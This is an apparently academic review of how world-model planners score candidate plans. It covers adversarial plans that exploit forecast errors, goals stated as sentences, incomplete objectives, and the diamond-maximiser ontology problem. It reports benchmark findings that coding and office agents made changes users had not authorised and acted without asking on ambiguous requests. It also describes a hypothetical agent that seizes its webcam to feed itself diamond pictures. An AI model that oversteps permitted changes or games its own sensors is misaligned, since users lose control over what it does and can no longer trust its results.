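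MetaWorld was the exception. None of the planner's own candidates succeeded there, and the score's ranking of the finalists was close to chance (0.94). The score did far worse than chance on recorded action sequences (1.99).

### Wrong forecast or wrong comparison

To separate errors in the forecast from errors in the comparison, Zhang and Li scored the outcome each candidate plan actually reached. They encoded the simulator's final image and measured its distance to the goal as usual, without using the predictor.

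With exact forecasts, normalised regret among JEPA-WM's finalists on PointMaze fell from 0.61 to 0.06, so forecast errors caused nearly all of the regret. On Push-T it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, because the planner still chose badly when it ranked its finalists by distance.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, ran a similar test on 112 short MetaWorld tasks. Using real outcomes, a successful plan scored better than a failed one in 94% of pairs. This fell to 54% with predicted outcomes, where chance is 50%. The method of comparing outcomes with the goal was sound, but the planner had filled its list with plans whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

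They also checked whether the planner had found a good plan. For each failure, they took a plan known to work and computed its cost. If that cost was lower than the cost of every plan the search had tried, the search was at fault, because the planner would have chosen the working plan if the search had tried it. Otherwise, the scoring was at fault, because it ranked a failing plan above the working one. The search caused 29 of 34 failures on Push-T with DINO-WM, and none of the 67 on MetaWorld.

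More computing power should help only in the first case, and their results mostly fit this. With DINO-WM, a search four times as large raised Push-T successes from 62 to 70 out of 96. On MetaWorld, the larger search found plans with a lower predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes went from 45 to 43. With JEPA-WM, they rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance. On a further 168 MetaWorld tasks, the best remedy was to retrieve the 30 recorded action sequences whose start and end best matched the hand's current and goal positions, then execute their average without using the model. This solved 127 tasks, while using the model to choose among the 30 sequences solved at most 87.

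A plan can fail because the search missed a better one, even when the scores are accurate. *IMWM* (2026) replaced the learned predictor with the true dynamics and found that planning barely improved, because the search still missed good plans. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) kept the model, the scoring function and the search budget fixed and changed only how the search draws its candidates. Success rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. The search must therefore cause some of the failures that researchers attribute to world models.

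### Why a more accurate model can choose worse

*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why training a model to make smaller prediction errors may not help, even when bad forecasts are the problem. The usual measure averages the squared error over all predictions, but choosing between plans requires accurate predictions of how they differ.

Suppose the goal is at position 20 on a line. Plan A would end at 10 and plan B at 12, so B is better. One model predicts 14 for A and 16 for B. Its squared error is 16 for each plan, but it still ranks B first because it overestimates both positions by the same amount. Another model predicts 11.5 for A and 10.5 for B. Its squared error is only 2.25 for each plan, but it ranks A first because it overestimates A's position and underestimates B's.

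Min and colleagues divided the errors of four kinds of world model in this way on four tasks, using 300 candidate plans from each of 256 starting states per task. The shared part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. They then used the true outcomes to correct one part at a time. In six of those 14 combinations, a developer who chose which part to correct by total error would have chosen wrong, because correcting only the differences between plans left more total error than correcting only the shared part but gave a better ranking and a better top 30.

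Shared error can still make the agent choose the wrong plan. If the goal is 13 instead of 20, the first model's forecasts of 14 for A and 16 for B make A look closer to the goal, although B is actually closer. In a separate test with LeWorldModel on two tasks, correcting the shared error helped more than correcting the predicted differences. The researchers could not identify what determines which correction matters. When they trained LeWorldModel with objectives meant to improve the predicted differences, some forecasts improved, but they could not confirm that planning did.

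In an extreme case, removing the training term that keeps LeWorldModel's encodings spread out cut prediction error by a factor of about 10,000 but lowered planning success on every task. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* proves that even two models with no prediction error can disagree about which of two goals is nearer in latent space. Stretching the latent space along one axis and adjusting the predictor to match changes the distances but leaves every prediction correct.

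A better target is the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans the planner considers. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that the planner's loss depends on this gap. The average gap over recorded data can be small even when this maximum is large, and search tends to find the plans where the gap is large.

### Plans that work only in the model

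Someone can start with a mosaic of coloured blocks and adjust it until an image classifier wrongly labels it a cat with near certainty. The resulting image is called an adversarial example. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) point out in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* that planning is a similar search, with actions in place of the image and a goal in place of "cat". They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it doesn't, and genuine if it does reach the goal.

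In one experiment, the search was stopped after every round and the current plan was executed in a simulator. On the Wall task with the DINO-WM world model, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout, so the search was replacing some working plans with plans that scored better but failed.

At round 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates also appeared in their true costs. By round 20, the figure had fallen to 44%, so the planner was selecting mostly on error.

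Tian and colleagues define a planner's adversarial rate as the share of problems that a plan from an earlier round of the search solves but the final plan fails. They measured it for 13 combinations of world model, task and search method. The rate was between 14% and 68% for seven combinations and 8% or lower for the other six. Those seven include all three world models and both search methods they tested, so the problem isn't limited to one system.

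Adversarial plans are hard to detect from the model's own output. On Wall, the predicted cost separated them from genuine plans no better than chance. Tests for unusual predictions did barely better, because the search had already selected for plans whose predicted end looks like an ordinary scene.

What can give a plan away is a mismatch between its actions and its forecast. The round-trip check uses a second small network, trained on real recordings, which looks at two successive states and estimates the actions that led from one to the other:

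1. The world model predicts the states that a candidate plan would pass through.
2. The small network reads the actions back from each pair of successive predicted states.
3. The check compares these with the actions in the plan and adds a penalty to the cost for any mismatch.

The models in the study predict one state for every five actions. Many sequences of five actions lead to the same state, so the network estimates only the sum of the actions. If a plan's five moves add up to 10 units to the right, but the predicted states look like the result of moving 6, the mismatch is 4. The penalty steers the search away from adversarial plans as long as it is larger for most of them than for genuine plans.

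| World model and task | Planner alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | 39% | 76% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall (another search method) | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube, with replanning | 70% | 81% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | 100% | 92% |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T | 67% | 52% |

The last two planners had adversarial rates of 0% and 6%, and the check seems to have made them worse. Tian and colleagues recommend measuring the rate first, on about 50 problems, and not adding the check to sound planners. Where the check is needed, it adds little to planning time, between 0.2% and 3.1% on the two tasks where they measured it.

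The Wall result comes from an inconsistency in the released training data, where the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both, and the planner exploited the contradiction by choosing actions that were too large. Correcting the positions and retraining raised success to 82%, slightly above the check. The error on held-out data, the usual measure of accuracy, had looked normal and so would not have revealed the fault.

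The check doesn't use the goal, so it can only find faults in forecasts. It would pass a plan that has a consistent forecast but a higher score than it deserves, as on Zhang and Li's Push-T task.

### How far replanning helps

These planners often do well in practice. With the released search and replanning every five steps, JEPA-WM solved 91.0% of PointMaze episodes, although its top-scored finalist was no better than a random one. The same search solved 77.1% with a single plan. With the small search, replanning raised success from 61.8% to 89.6%. Even if the plan with the best score is often the wrong one, its first step can still go in roughly the right direction.

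Replanning corrects bad forecasts better than bad comparisons, which may be why it helped less on Push-T. With the released search, replanning raised JEPA-WM's success on that task from 67.4% to 68.1%. With the small search, it raised success from 12.5% to 36.1%, but replanning also involves six times as much search. When Zhang and Li used the same total amount of search on a single plan, success reached 48.6%, so the new observations brought no visible benefit. Two tasks are weak evidence for a general rule, but the pattern matches the earlier control with real outcomes.

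Replacing a poor measure of the goal with a learned one can make planning worse. Zhang and Li trained a network on PointMaze to estimate the number of steps to the goal. On fixed sets of candidates, it halved the regret. Inside the planner, however, it lowered successes from 33 of 48 to 28 when it chose among the final candidates, and to 21 when it guided the whole search. This was partly because the network measured a slightly different goal, since it took the ball's speed into account while success depends only on position.

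Replanning also takes time. V-JEPA 2-AC spends about 16 seconds planning each action on a real robot, which is acceptable for a stationary arm but much too slow for a car.

Above all, replanning assumes that the agent can recover from its first few steps. Chowdhury and colleagues tested planners that replan regularly on tasks with thin ice, a cracked floor or a patch that breaks the robot's arm. Once the robot has fallen or broken its arm, a new observation comes too late to help, because no plan leads to the goal. A planner that predicted one future per plan solved at least 99.5% of the problems with the hazards switched off, but between 57.5% and 77.5% with them on, depending on the task.

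An agent that could tell which steps are reversible would know where replanning protects it. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) shows how to calculate this for planning problems with explicit rules, by checking whether the agent can undo every possible outcome of an action within a fixed budget. It suggests using the result to decide which actions an agent may take on its own. An agent with a learned world model would have to estimate reversibility with the same model whose errors the search exploits.

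Accounting for risk doesn't always help either. In one of Chowdhury and colleagues' tasks, a robot has to push a block to a goal on the far side of a pit. Their risk-aware planner succeeded in 13.5% of trials, while LeWorldModel's original planner, which ignores the risk and pushes the block straight across, succeeded in 37.5%. The safe route first leads away from the goal, and the risk-aware planner did not plan far enough ahead to complete it.

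## A goal given as a sentence: matching words to predicted outcomes

A photograph of a finished task specifies more than the task requires. If the task is to put a red block to the left of a blue one, the photograph also shows the lighting, the position of the arm and the exact gap between the blocks. Differences in any of these can increase the distance between the encodings of the photograph and the predicted outcome. The sentence "put the red block to the left of the blue block" specifies only the relation between the two blocks. Many scenes satisfy it, including unwanted ones, such as a scene in which the arm has knocked a glass off the table.

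A goal sentence is much easier to supply than a goal image. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounded World Model* that, with images, someone has to photograph the end state in the actual scene before the robot can act, and take another photograph for each intermediate stage. A sentence is available at once, and people can split a long one into steps. But the evaluator can't subtract a sentence from a predicted encoding, so it needs some link between words and predicted states.

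### Words and futures in one space

Video search already compares sentences with pictures. It uses an embedding model, which turns a clip or a text into a list of numbers (an embedding) and learns to give a clip and its description similar lists. Each embedding is a vector of length 1, so multiplying two embeddings entry by entry and adding up the products gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical embeddings and 0 for unrelated ones. For example, with two numbers per embedding, an instruction might be at (0.6, 0.8). A plan whose predicted future is at (0.8, 0.6) then scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and a plan whose predicted future is at (1, 0) scores 0.6.

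Li and colleagues leave such a model unchanged and train only a predictor that works inside it:

1. For each candidate plan, a renderer draws the robot arm moving along the planned path, on a black background.
2. The embedding model's vision encoder encodes these drawings together with the current camera image.
3. The predictor turns the result into a forecast of how the encoder would encode the real video, including what happens to the objects.
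4. The embedding model condenses this forecast into a single embedding, and produces another from the instruction and the current image.
5. The planner carries out the plan with the highest cosine similarity.

The predictor learns from videos and recorded actions, without any descriptions. All the knowledge of what words mean comes from the embedding model.

The main test, WISER, measures whether a robot understands which object an instruction refers to. Each simulated scene has four cubes and three printed pictures, and the instruction tells the robot to put one cube on one picture, often in words that require some general knowledge. The 288 test tasks use new pictures and wordings but the same 12 motions as the training tasks, and the planner only has to choose among recordings of those motions. The planner solved 92% of the training tasks and 87% of the test tasks. After fine-tuning on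 the same recordings, ten policies that go straight from image and instruction to movement, without a forecast, averaged 90% on the training tasks but 22% on the test tasks. They still picked up and placed cubes cleanly, but they chose the wrong cube or picture.

The researchers helped the planner by splitting each instruction into a "pick up" part and a "place" part, and using the gripper's contact sensor to decide which part to score. With the whole instruction, the planner succeeded 73% of the time, still well above the best policy's 47%. Splitting the instruction made that policy worse.

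Li and colleagues also replaced the forecasts with encodings of what really happened. This raised success only from 87% to 93%, so forecast errors cost about 6 percentage points. They then repeated the test with other embedding models, again using true futures:

| Embedding model | Test tasks solved with true futures |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B (the one used above) | 93% |
| WeMM-Embedding-9B | 88% |
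| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 33% |
| Perception Encoder | 0% |

Every planner in the table had the exact outcome of each motion. With the 2B model, which is from the same family as the 8B one, the planner still failed two thirds of the tasks because the model's scores ranked the wrong outcome first. Picking one of the 12 motions at random would be right about 8% of the time, so using the scores from the last model in the table was worse than choosing at random.

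In a more realistic simulation, the planner chose among 16 candidate movements and completed all 70 trials. V-JEPA 2-AC received a goal photograph and the same candidates, and completed 25. Every time it failed, it had chosen the wrong object or destination. The two systems have different encoders and predictors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using words, but it shows that a photograph that specifies everything can still be a poor guide to which object matters.

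These tests give the planner little chance to exploit scoring errors, since it picks from 12 or 16 sensible movements. In one test, it searched freely for where a straight push should end. The chosen push moved the right cube by at least 3 cm in 153 of 300 trials and never moved a wrong one. The similarity score only ranks the candidates, so it can't show that a goal is out of reach. If all the candidates are bad, the robot carries out the least bad one.

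### A critic that learns from spoiled plans

If the forecast is itself text, a language model can read it alongside the goal. In *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model*, Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues (2025) train a world model that takes a video as input and describes in words how each further action would change the scene. A user's goal tends to be short, such as "cook tomato and eggs", so the model first writes a "goal interpretation": the eggs need to be cooked, mixed with the tomatoes and seasoned. A second language model, the critic, takes the goal, the interpretation and the predicted steps, and returns a cost.

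Nobody has to rate plans to train this critic. Its training examples come from taking part of a real plan and altering it. Adding the correct next step should lower the cost, while adding a step from an unrelated task or shuffling the steps should raise it. Training pushes the costs in each pair apart until they differ by at least a fixed margin. For a plan that starts "crack the eggs, whisk them", the critic learns to give a lower cost after "pour them into the pan" and a higher one after "sand the table leg".

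To test the critic, Chen and colleagues added irrelevant steps to the end of complete plans and checked whether the cost was lowest where the original plan ended. The critic found that point in 96.9% of plans from the same kind of data as its training set, compared with 67.3% for the best general-purpose text-matching model. On plans from outside sources, the figures were 50.0% and 49.3%, with chance at about 12%. The outside plans list only actions, without the resulting states, which may explain part of the drop. When Chen and colleagues removed the state descriptions from their own data, accuracy fell by 8.8 points.

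Removing the goal interpretation, which spells out what the user left unsaid, lowered performance by only 0.6 points. But this test is probably a weak measure of how much those details matter, because a step from an unrelated task is easy to reject without knowing that the eggs should be seasoned.

The system generates 20 plans and keeps the one with the lowest cost. Five people compared its plans with those of other systems, and the results gave it an Elo rating (the scale used for chess players) of 1261. A version of the same model without this selection is listed at 992. A gap of 269 points corresponds to winning about 82% of direct comparisons. But the paper describes the lower-rated version inconsistently. According to its table, this version writes a single plan without searching, but according to the text, it deliberately keeps the plan with the highest cost. If the text is right,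 the gap is between the lowest-cost and highest-cost plans, and the gain over not searching is probably smaller. The raters also judged plans by reading them, so a plan could win without working in a real kitchen.

### Classifying whether the goal holds

A third kind of evaluator judges whether or not a goal would be true in a predicted state. The simplest version uses a separate classifier for each goal, so every new sentence would require new training. *Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026) avoids this with one network that takes both the predicted state and the words of the goal, and outputs the probability that the goal holds. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) proposes three plans, a world model predicts their outcomes, and the robot prefers plans that the classifier accepts.

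The classifier learned from simulated scenes, in which the blocks' coordinates determine whether "red is left of blue" is true. It also learned from the world model's predictions, which should reduce the mismatch between real and predicted encodings that Singh found in TwoRoom. It reads the image as a 16 × 16 grid. Eze and Crick explain that averaging the grid into a single embedding makes "red left of blue" and "blue left of red" nearly indistinguishable. Some embedding models may preserve more of the layout, since Li and colleagues' planner handled instructions involving spatial relations.

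On photographs of 42 real scenes, the system ranked a correct plan first in 71%. A rival world model with its own goal classifier did so in 24%, and a random choice would be right about 6% of the time. Eze and Crick also replaced each photograph with a simulated image of the same scene, using block positions estimated from the photograph. This raised the system's score to 97.6% and the rival's to 71.4%, so much of the error came from the difference between real and simulated images. The two classifiers were trained on different models' predictions, so the comparison tests each world model together with its classifier.

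The robot's overall success rate is weaker evidence. The robot completed 83% of its tasks with the checks and 53% without them. But the vision-language model's first plan was correct in 93% of the 60 trials, so the checks prevented at most four bad plans. Most of the other failures were slips in grasping or placing, which the checks were not designed to prevent.

### A language model as the judge

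A developer can also skip the special training and ask a general model whether an outcome fits a description. Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *As Expected?*, measured how well this works for a related comparison. Their agent writes down several actions at once, with the result it expects from each, such as "the robot picks up a pear from the left counter". After each action, a vision-language model judges from the new camera image whether the expected result occurred. If it didn't, the agent discards the remaining actions and plans again.

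The researchers labelled 300 of these pairs by hand. In 232 easy cases the action had failed and nothing had changed, and the model judged 202 of them correctly (87%). In 68 hard cases the action had changed something, and the model had to decide whether the change was the expected one. It got 44 right (65%).

This compares an expectation with an observed result, whereas a planner's evaluator compares a goal with a forecast. The hard cases are probably the better guide to planning, because most plans worth considering change something. The difficulty also seems to lie mainly in reading images, since a simple comparison of embeddings agreed almost perfectly with the human labels when the result came as text. A perfect match would show only that an action did what the agent expected, and Zhu and colleagues note that the strategy behind it could still be wrong for the task.

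### What the sentence does not mention

Even an evaluator that matches words to outcomes perfectly needs a rule for the variables the words leave out. It can ignore them, as Verify2Act's classifier does. That classifier's training labels depend only on where the objects in the goal are, so a broken glass elsewhere on the table doesn't affect them. The evaluator can instead penalise changes to those variables. Comparing outcomes with a goal photograph does this for everything in the frame, whether or not that is wanted.

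Making a cup of tea uses water, electricity and a tea bag, and moves a mug. If penalties count each of these changes against a plan, the best-scoring plan may be to do nothing. To avoid that, someone has to list the acceptable changes, which means writing down much of what the goal sentence left out.

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses a thought experiment to show what can happen when a device ignores variables that its goal doesn't mention. The device, called the Outcome Pump, resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. Your mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so you show it her photograph and set it to favour outcomes in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The device also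 has a regret button and avoids outcomes in which you press it, but a burning beam kills you before you can.

The Outcome Pump selects among real outcomes rather than forecasts, so the fault lies entirely in the score. Distance from the building is a reasonable measure of success among the rescues a person would think of, but the largest distances among all physically possible events come from explosions. Yudkowsky argues that adding exceptions one at a time won't fix this and that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality," because people care about too many things, including the mother's health and state of mind, the family dog, and the rescuers' lives.

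That conclusion depends on how much the device can do. A planner that chooses among 12 recorded ways of moving a cube can follow a very incomplete instruction without disaster, because none of the 12 does much harm. Yudkowsky allows for this by setting aside genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent". As the range of possible plans grows, the instruction has to rule out more of them.

### Optimising an incomplete list

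In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalize this worry as a theorem. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and their utility *U* rises with each one. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. Resources are limited, so a feasible state *s* must satisfy *C*(*s*) ≤ 0. *C* also rises with every attribute, so at the limit, more of one attribute means less of another. The robot scores states with a fixed function that covers only some of the attributes and rises with each of those, and it raises this score as high as the limit allows. *U*, *C* and the scoring function are all continuous.

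If the process settles down, every attribute the goal leaves out ends at its lowest possible value, because if one were any higher, the robot could lower it and spend the freed resources on an attribute the goal mentions.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The system's score includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that it starts with high diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can fall below zero:

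| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The incomplete score is useful at first, because revenue and engagement were the neglected attributes. After the halfway point, the score keeps rising while utility falls. The last step raises the score by about 0.1 but lowers utility by nearly 2.

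The damage stops there only because no attribute can go below zero. The main theorem covers worlds in which attributes can fall much further. It assumes that for every utility level *u*, the feasible states with utility of at least *u* form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Under this assumption, if at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, optimising an incomplete score eventually brings utility down to *u* or below, however low *u* is. The compactness condition is also necessary for this guarantee.

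An example with two attributes shows the effect. Let utility be *x* + *y*, let the limit be 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 16, and start at *x* = *y* = 3, where utility is 6. Under this limit *x* must stay below 4, but lowering *y* always lets *x* rise slightly, so a robot that maximises only *x* lowers *y* as far as it can. If *y* can fall to −10, *x* ends at about 3.9999 and utility at about −6. If *y* can fall to −100, utility ends at about −96. The robot gives up a large amount of *y* for a tiny gain in *x* because its score doesn't include *y*.

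How far the theorem applies to a real agent depends on its assumptions. A robot that stops partway may do some good, as in the table, and the loss is limited if an attribute's worst case is mild. The theorem also assumes that nobody corrects the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular corrections can guarantee improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond. At each correction, the person must also choose the attributes that matter most at that moment. If the robot carries out a single irreversible plan, the person has no time to make these corrections.

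They also consider the strictest penalty on changes, which requires the robot to keep every unmentioned attribute exactly where it was. Any gain on a suitable score is then a real gain. In the recommendation example, however, diversity and well-being of 7 each already use 98 of the 100 units, and the starting point already makes the best use of the remaining 2. The robot therefore can't do any harm or any good, although a utility of 20 was available. The rule also requires the robot to know which attributes to protect, even though nobody mentioned them.

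### How much a language model fills in

One reply is that people leave things out because they expect the listener to know them. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of advice for people living under severe constraints, cites the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers give only as much information as the listener needs. The Outcome Pump has no information about mothers or fires, but human text contains a great deal about both, so a model trained on it would hardly need the goal to specify that the mother should come out alive.

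There is good evidence that models fill in some of what people leave unsaid. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested models on 60 requirements across three tasks and found that they often met requirements left out of the instructions. They did so inconsistently, and updates to the models made these guesses less reliable. Writing out every requirement made the instructions long, which lowered performance.

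Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, studied 100 real sessions of people working with coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later additions from the project itself. In one example, the owner of a shop whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries the payment. According to the logs, the first attempt has usually gone through, so an agent that does exactly as asked will charge customers twice.

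They then built 64 tasks of this kind, each with five requirements that the agent can discover from the project but that the instruction mostly omits. Models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements when they treated the instruction as evidence of what the user needs than when they carried it out literally. But the share of tasks in which they met all five was 53 to 67 points lower than with complete instructions. Many of the agents that failed never opened the record that would have shown them what was required, or saw the evidence and didn't use it. Other tests also show a gap. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave 16 models 205 scenarios with unstated constraints, and the best model passed 48.3%.

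Leaving things alone seems to be easier than discovering what to add. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks, and scored whether they reached the goal separately from whether they stayed within a list of permitted changes. For example, a model asked to reply to a customer's email might also comment on an internal ticket about the same problem. The models reached the goal in 89.2% of runs, and 12.8% of those successful runs included a change that the user had not authorised. When the request was unambiguous, 4.1% of successful runs did. The list of permitted changes serves the same purpose as a penalty without blocking the task, but the benchmark's designers wrote a list for every task.

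These results concern agents that read an instruction and act on it. They count in favour of a planner's evaluator only if the same knowledge affects its score. In a note added to his essay in 2024, Yudkowsky said it had always been about how much information a goal must contain to capture human values, not whether an AI could understand them. One way to bring a model's knowledge into the score is Chen and colleagues' critic, which reads the written-out interpretation along with the goal. But a search over many plans using this critic would favour outcomes that it overrates, including any that exploit a gap in the interpretation.

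Sometimes background knowledge can't resolve an ambiguous goal. In one of the office tasks, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but the thread contains two emails from Alice with that subject. An evaluator could give a perfect score to the predicted outcome of forwarding either one, because both fit the sentence, so the agent needs to ask which one the user means. The models were explicitly instructed to ask when a request was ambiguous, but in 38.8% of runs on such tasks they made a change without asking. *AM-Bench* (2026), which also found that agents rarely ask about unclear constraints, advises users to state the constraints before they describe the result they want.

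## The diamond maximiser: a goal the world model has no variable for

A goal can be fully specified and still not match anything in an agent's world model. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) presents this as the problem of writing a program that, with practically unlimited computing power, would create about as much diamond as is physically possible. Yudkowsky chose diamond because physics and chemistry define it exactly, so any difficulty can't come from the vagueness or complexity of human wishes.

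### A goal with an exact definition

The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms that have covalent bonds (bonds of shared electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way, so ten atoms bonded for one year count as much as one atom bonded for ten years.

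The definition can include a few odd cases as long as diamond gets the highest score. In the gas neopentane, one carbon atom in five has four carbon neighbours and would count. But almost every atom in a diamond counts, so an agent with a limited supply of carbon would still make diamond. A small error in the wording could do more harm. A reader's comment under the essay quotes the definition with three bonds instead of four, which would describe graphite, and asks whether the number should be four.

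The exact goal removes the difficulty with the Outcome Pump, whose instructions covered only a small part of what its user wanted. Unlimited computing power removes failures where a search misses good plans. Yudkowsky also describes a simpler version, the unreflective diamond maximiser, which runs on a computer outside the world and meets no other agents that could predict it. This agent doesn't have to model itself or protect its hardware. He thinks the main difficulty left is ontology identification, which means finding the parts of the agent's model that represent the things its goal refers to. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted in a comment that this was much easier than the real problem.

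### Programs with no place to count diamonds

The best-known design for an agent with unlimited computing power is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. Its world model is a weighted collection of all possible programs that take the agent's actions as input and output predictions of its sensor readings and rewards. AIXI works as follows:

1. It gives each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length. A program of 13 bits starts with an eighth of the weight of a program of 10 bits.
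2. As readings come in, it moves weight from programs that predicted them badly to programs that predicted them well.
3. For each possible action, it averages the future rewards that the programs predict, according to their weights. It then takes the action with the highest average.

In symbols, AIXI chooses the action *a* that maximises

> Σ *w*(*q*) · *R*(*q*, *a*)

where the sum runs over all programs *q*, *w*(*q*) is a program's current weight and *R*(*q*, *a*) is the reward it predicts. A diamond maximiser would need *D*(*q*, *a*) in place of *R*(*q*, *a*), where *D* is the amount of diamond in the world that program *q* describes. Nobody knows how to write *D*.

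Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a website that Yudkowsky started, explains why. Programmers can interpret a program's output because it has the same format as the data from the agent's webcam, but nothing tells them how to interpret what happens inside the program. One program might contain a detailed list of atoms in an unknown format. Another might simulate a universe in which a civilisation evolves and becomes good at predicting webcam data. To read a diamond count from the second program, *D* would have to find the civilisation and work out how its members think. Even then, it could read the count only if they had already calculated how much diamond the agent's world contains.

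The heating controller had no such problem, because its forecast and its target were values of the same variable. In AIXI's programs, the only variables with a known meaning are the sensor readings and the rewards.

Designers could instead define the goal in terms of those readings. Peter de Blanc, who first defined the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), notes that this avoids the problem because the set of possible readings stays the same however much the agent learns. He finds the solution unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. An agent whose goal is to see pictures of diamonds could take control of its webcam and show itself those pictures.

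### Counting atoms in a world that has smaller parts

Another option is to give the agent a model that its programmers can read. Suppose they know about atoms but not about nuclei. They build a variant, AIXI-atomic, in which every hypothesis is a simulated universe of classical atoms. Each atom is an entry with a type number (6 for carbon) followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. *D* is now easy to write. It counts the type-6 entries whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 entries. Arbital also assumes that the agent knows how to convert each simulated universe into webcam data, which sets aside the separate question of where in the universe the agent is.

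The real universe has nuclei and obeys quantum mechanics, so the following happens:

1. The agent's experiments give results that no ordinary arrangement of classical atoms would produce.
2. The agent can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses includes smaller parts.
3. Its confidence therefore shifts to the simplest atomic universe that still predicts the results. This is probably a universe with an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows.
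4. The counting rule finds the type-6 entries in that universe, including any in the computer itself. It doesn't count the carbon in the simulation, which is only a pattern in the computer's memory.
5. The agent chooses its actions by their expected effect on diamond outside the supposed simulation.

It isn't obvious what such an agent would do, but it would have no direct reason to make the diamonds its programmers wanted.

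The agent could still predict its sensor readings very well. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives a bound for this kind of learning. If a hypothesis starts with weight *w*, the agent's predictions can be worse than that hypothesis's by at most log(1/*w*) in total. For a starting weight of 1/1024, this is 10 bits over the agent's whole life. The agent falls one bit behind when it gives an event that happens half the probability the hypothesis gave it. The bound holds even if every hypothesis is false, but it doesn't cover latent variables, such as the number of carbon atoms, which the agent may estimate badly. Programmers who checked only the agent's predictions would therefore miss the fault.

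### Why indifference works like disbelief

Adding universes made of quarks to the agent's hypotheses would not help if the counting rule stayed the same. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, describes an agent that comes to accept nuclear physics but can no longer find any carbon atoms in its model. Suppose that its rule returns 0 whenever it finds no type-6 entries, and that the agent is 99.9999% sure that atoms have parts. It compares two plans:

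| Plan | Diamonds if atoms have parts | Diamonds if atoms are basic | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000,000 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0.000002 |

The billion diamonds add nothing to plan A's score, so the agent chooses B. An agent certain that atoms are basic would score A at 1 and B at 2, and also choose B.

The two agents always agree. Let *p* be the probability that atoms are basic, and let *c* be the constant score that the rule gives to every other kind of universe. The expected score of plan *a* is then

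> (1 − *p*) · *c* + *p* · (expected diamonds from *a* if atoms are basic)

The first term is the same for every plan, because no plan can change which physics is true. Only the second term affects the ranking, which is the same for any *p* above zero. Even a one-in-a-million possibility therefore determines the ranking, because it is the only case in which the agent's plans get different scores.

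Programmers today know about quantum mechanics and could avoid this particular mistake. But Arbital points out that physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and there may be something more basic that they haven't discovered yet.

### Rebinding the goal and the carbon-14 question

A person who wanted diamonds and then learned about nuclei would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would go on wanting diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding, and says that there is not yet even a candidate formula for it.

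The difficulty is partly that the new description makes distinctions the old one didn't. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight. It forms the same chemical bonds but is heavier and slowly decays into nitrogen. A goal written by people who had never heard of neutrons doesn't specify whether carbon-14 counts as carbon.

Yudkowsky's definition includes carbon-14, since he allows any number of neutrons. But in Arbital's sketch of a search for carbon in an unfamiliar model, the pattern is six each of three kinds of smaller parts, which would exclude carbon-14 because it has eight neutrons. Both definitions are consistent with physics, so someone has to decide which one they want.

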